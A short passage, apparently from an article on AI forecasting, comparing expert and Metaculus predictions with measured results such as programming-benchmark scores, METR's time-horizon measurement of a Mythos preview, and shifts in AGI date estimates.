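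Neither group's forecasts have kept up with AI's test results. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% after the survey closed, though a reader pointed out that this meant solving just five of the 15 problems then in the set. In spring 2026 both groups predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. Their medians were about three and a half hours, up from one and a half when the survey opened. Before it closed, the evaluation organization METR had measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at three hours and six minutes.

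Grace and colleagues note that Metaculus users moved their date for the harder AGI question from 2039 in early 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Without the 2024 HLMI result, we can't tell whether conference authors' forecasts moved as quickly. Their one large shift was about the same size as the Metaculus drop in early 2022, but it appeared only in the October 2023 survey, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out.
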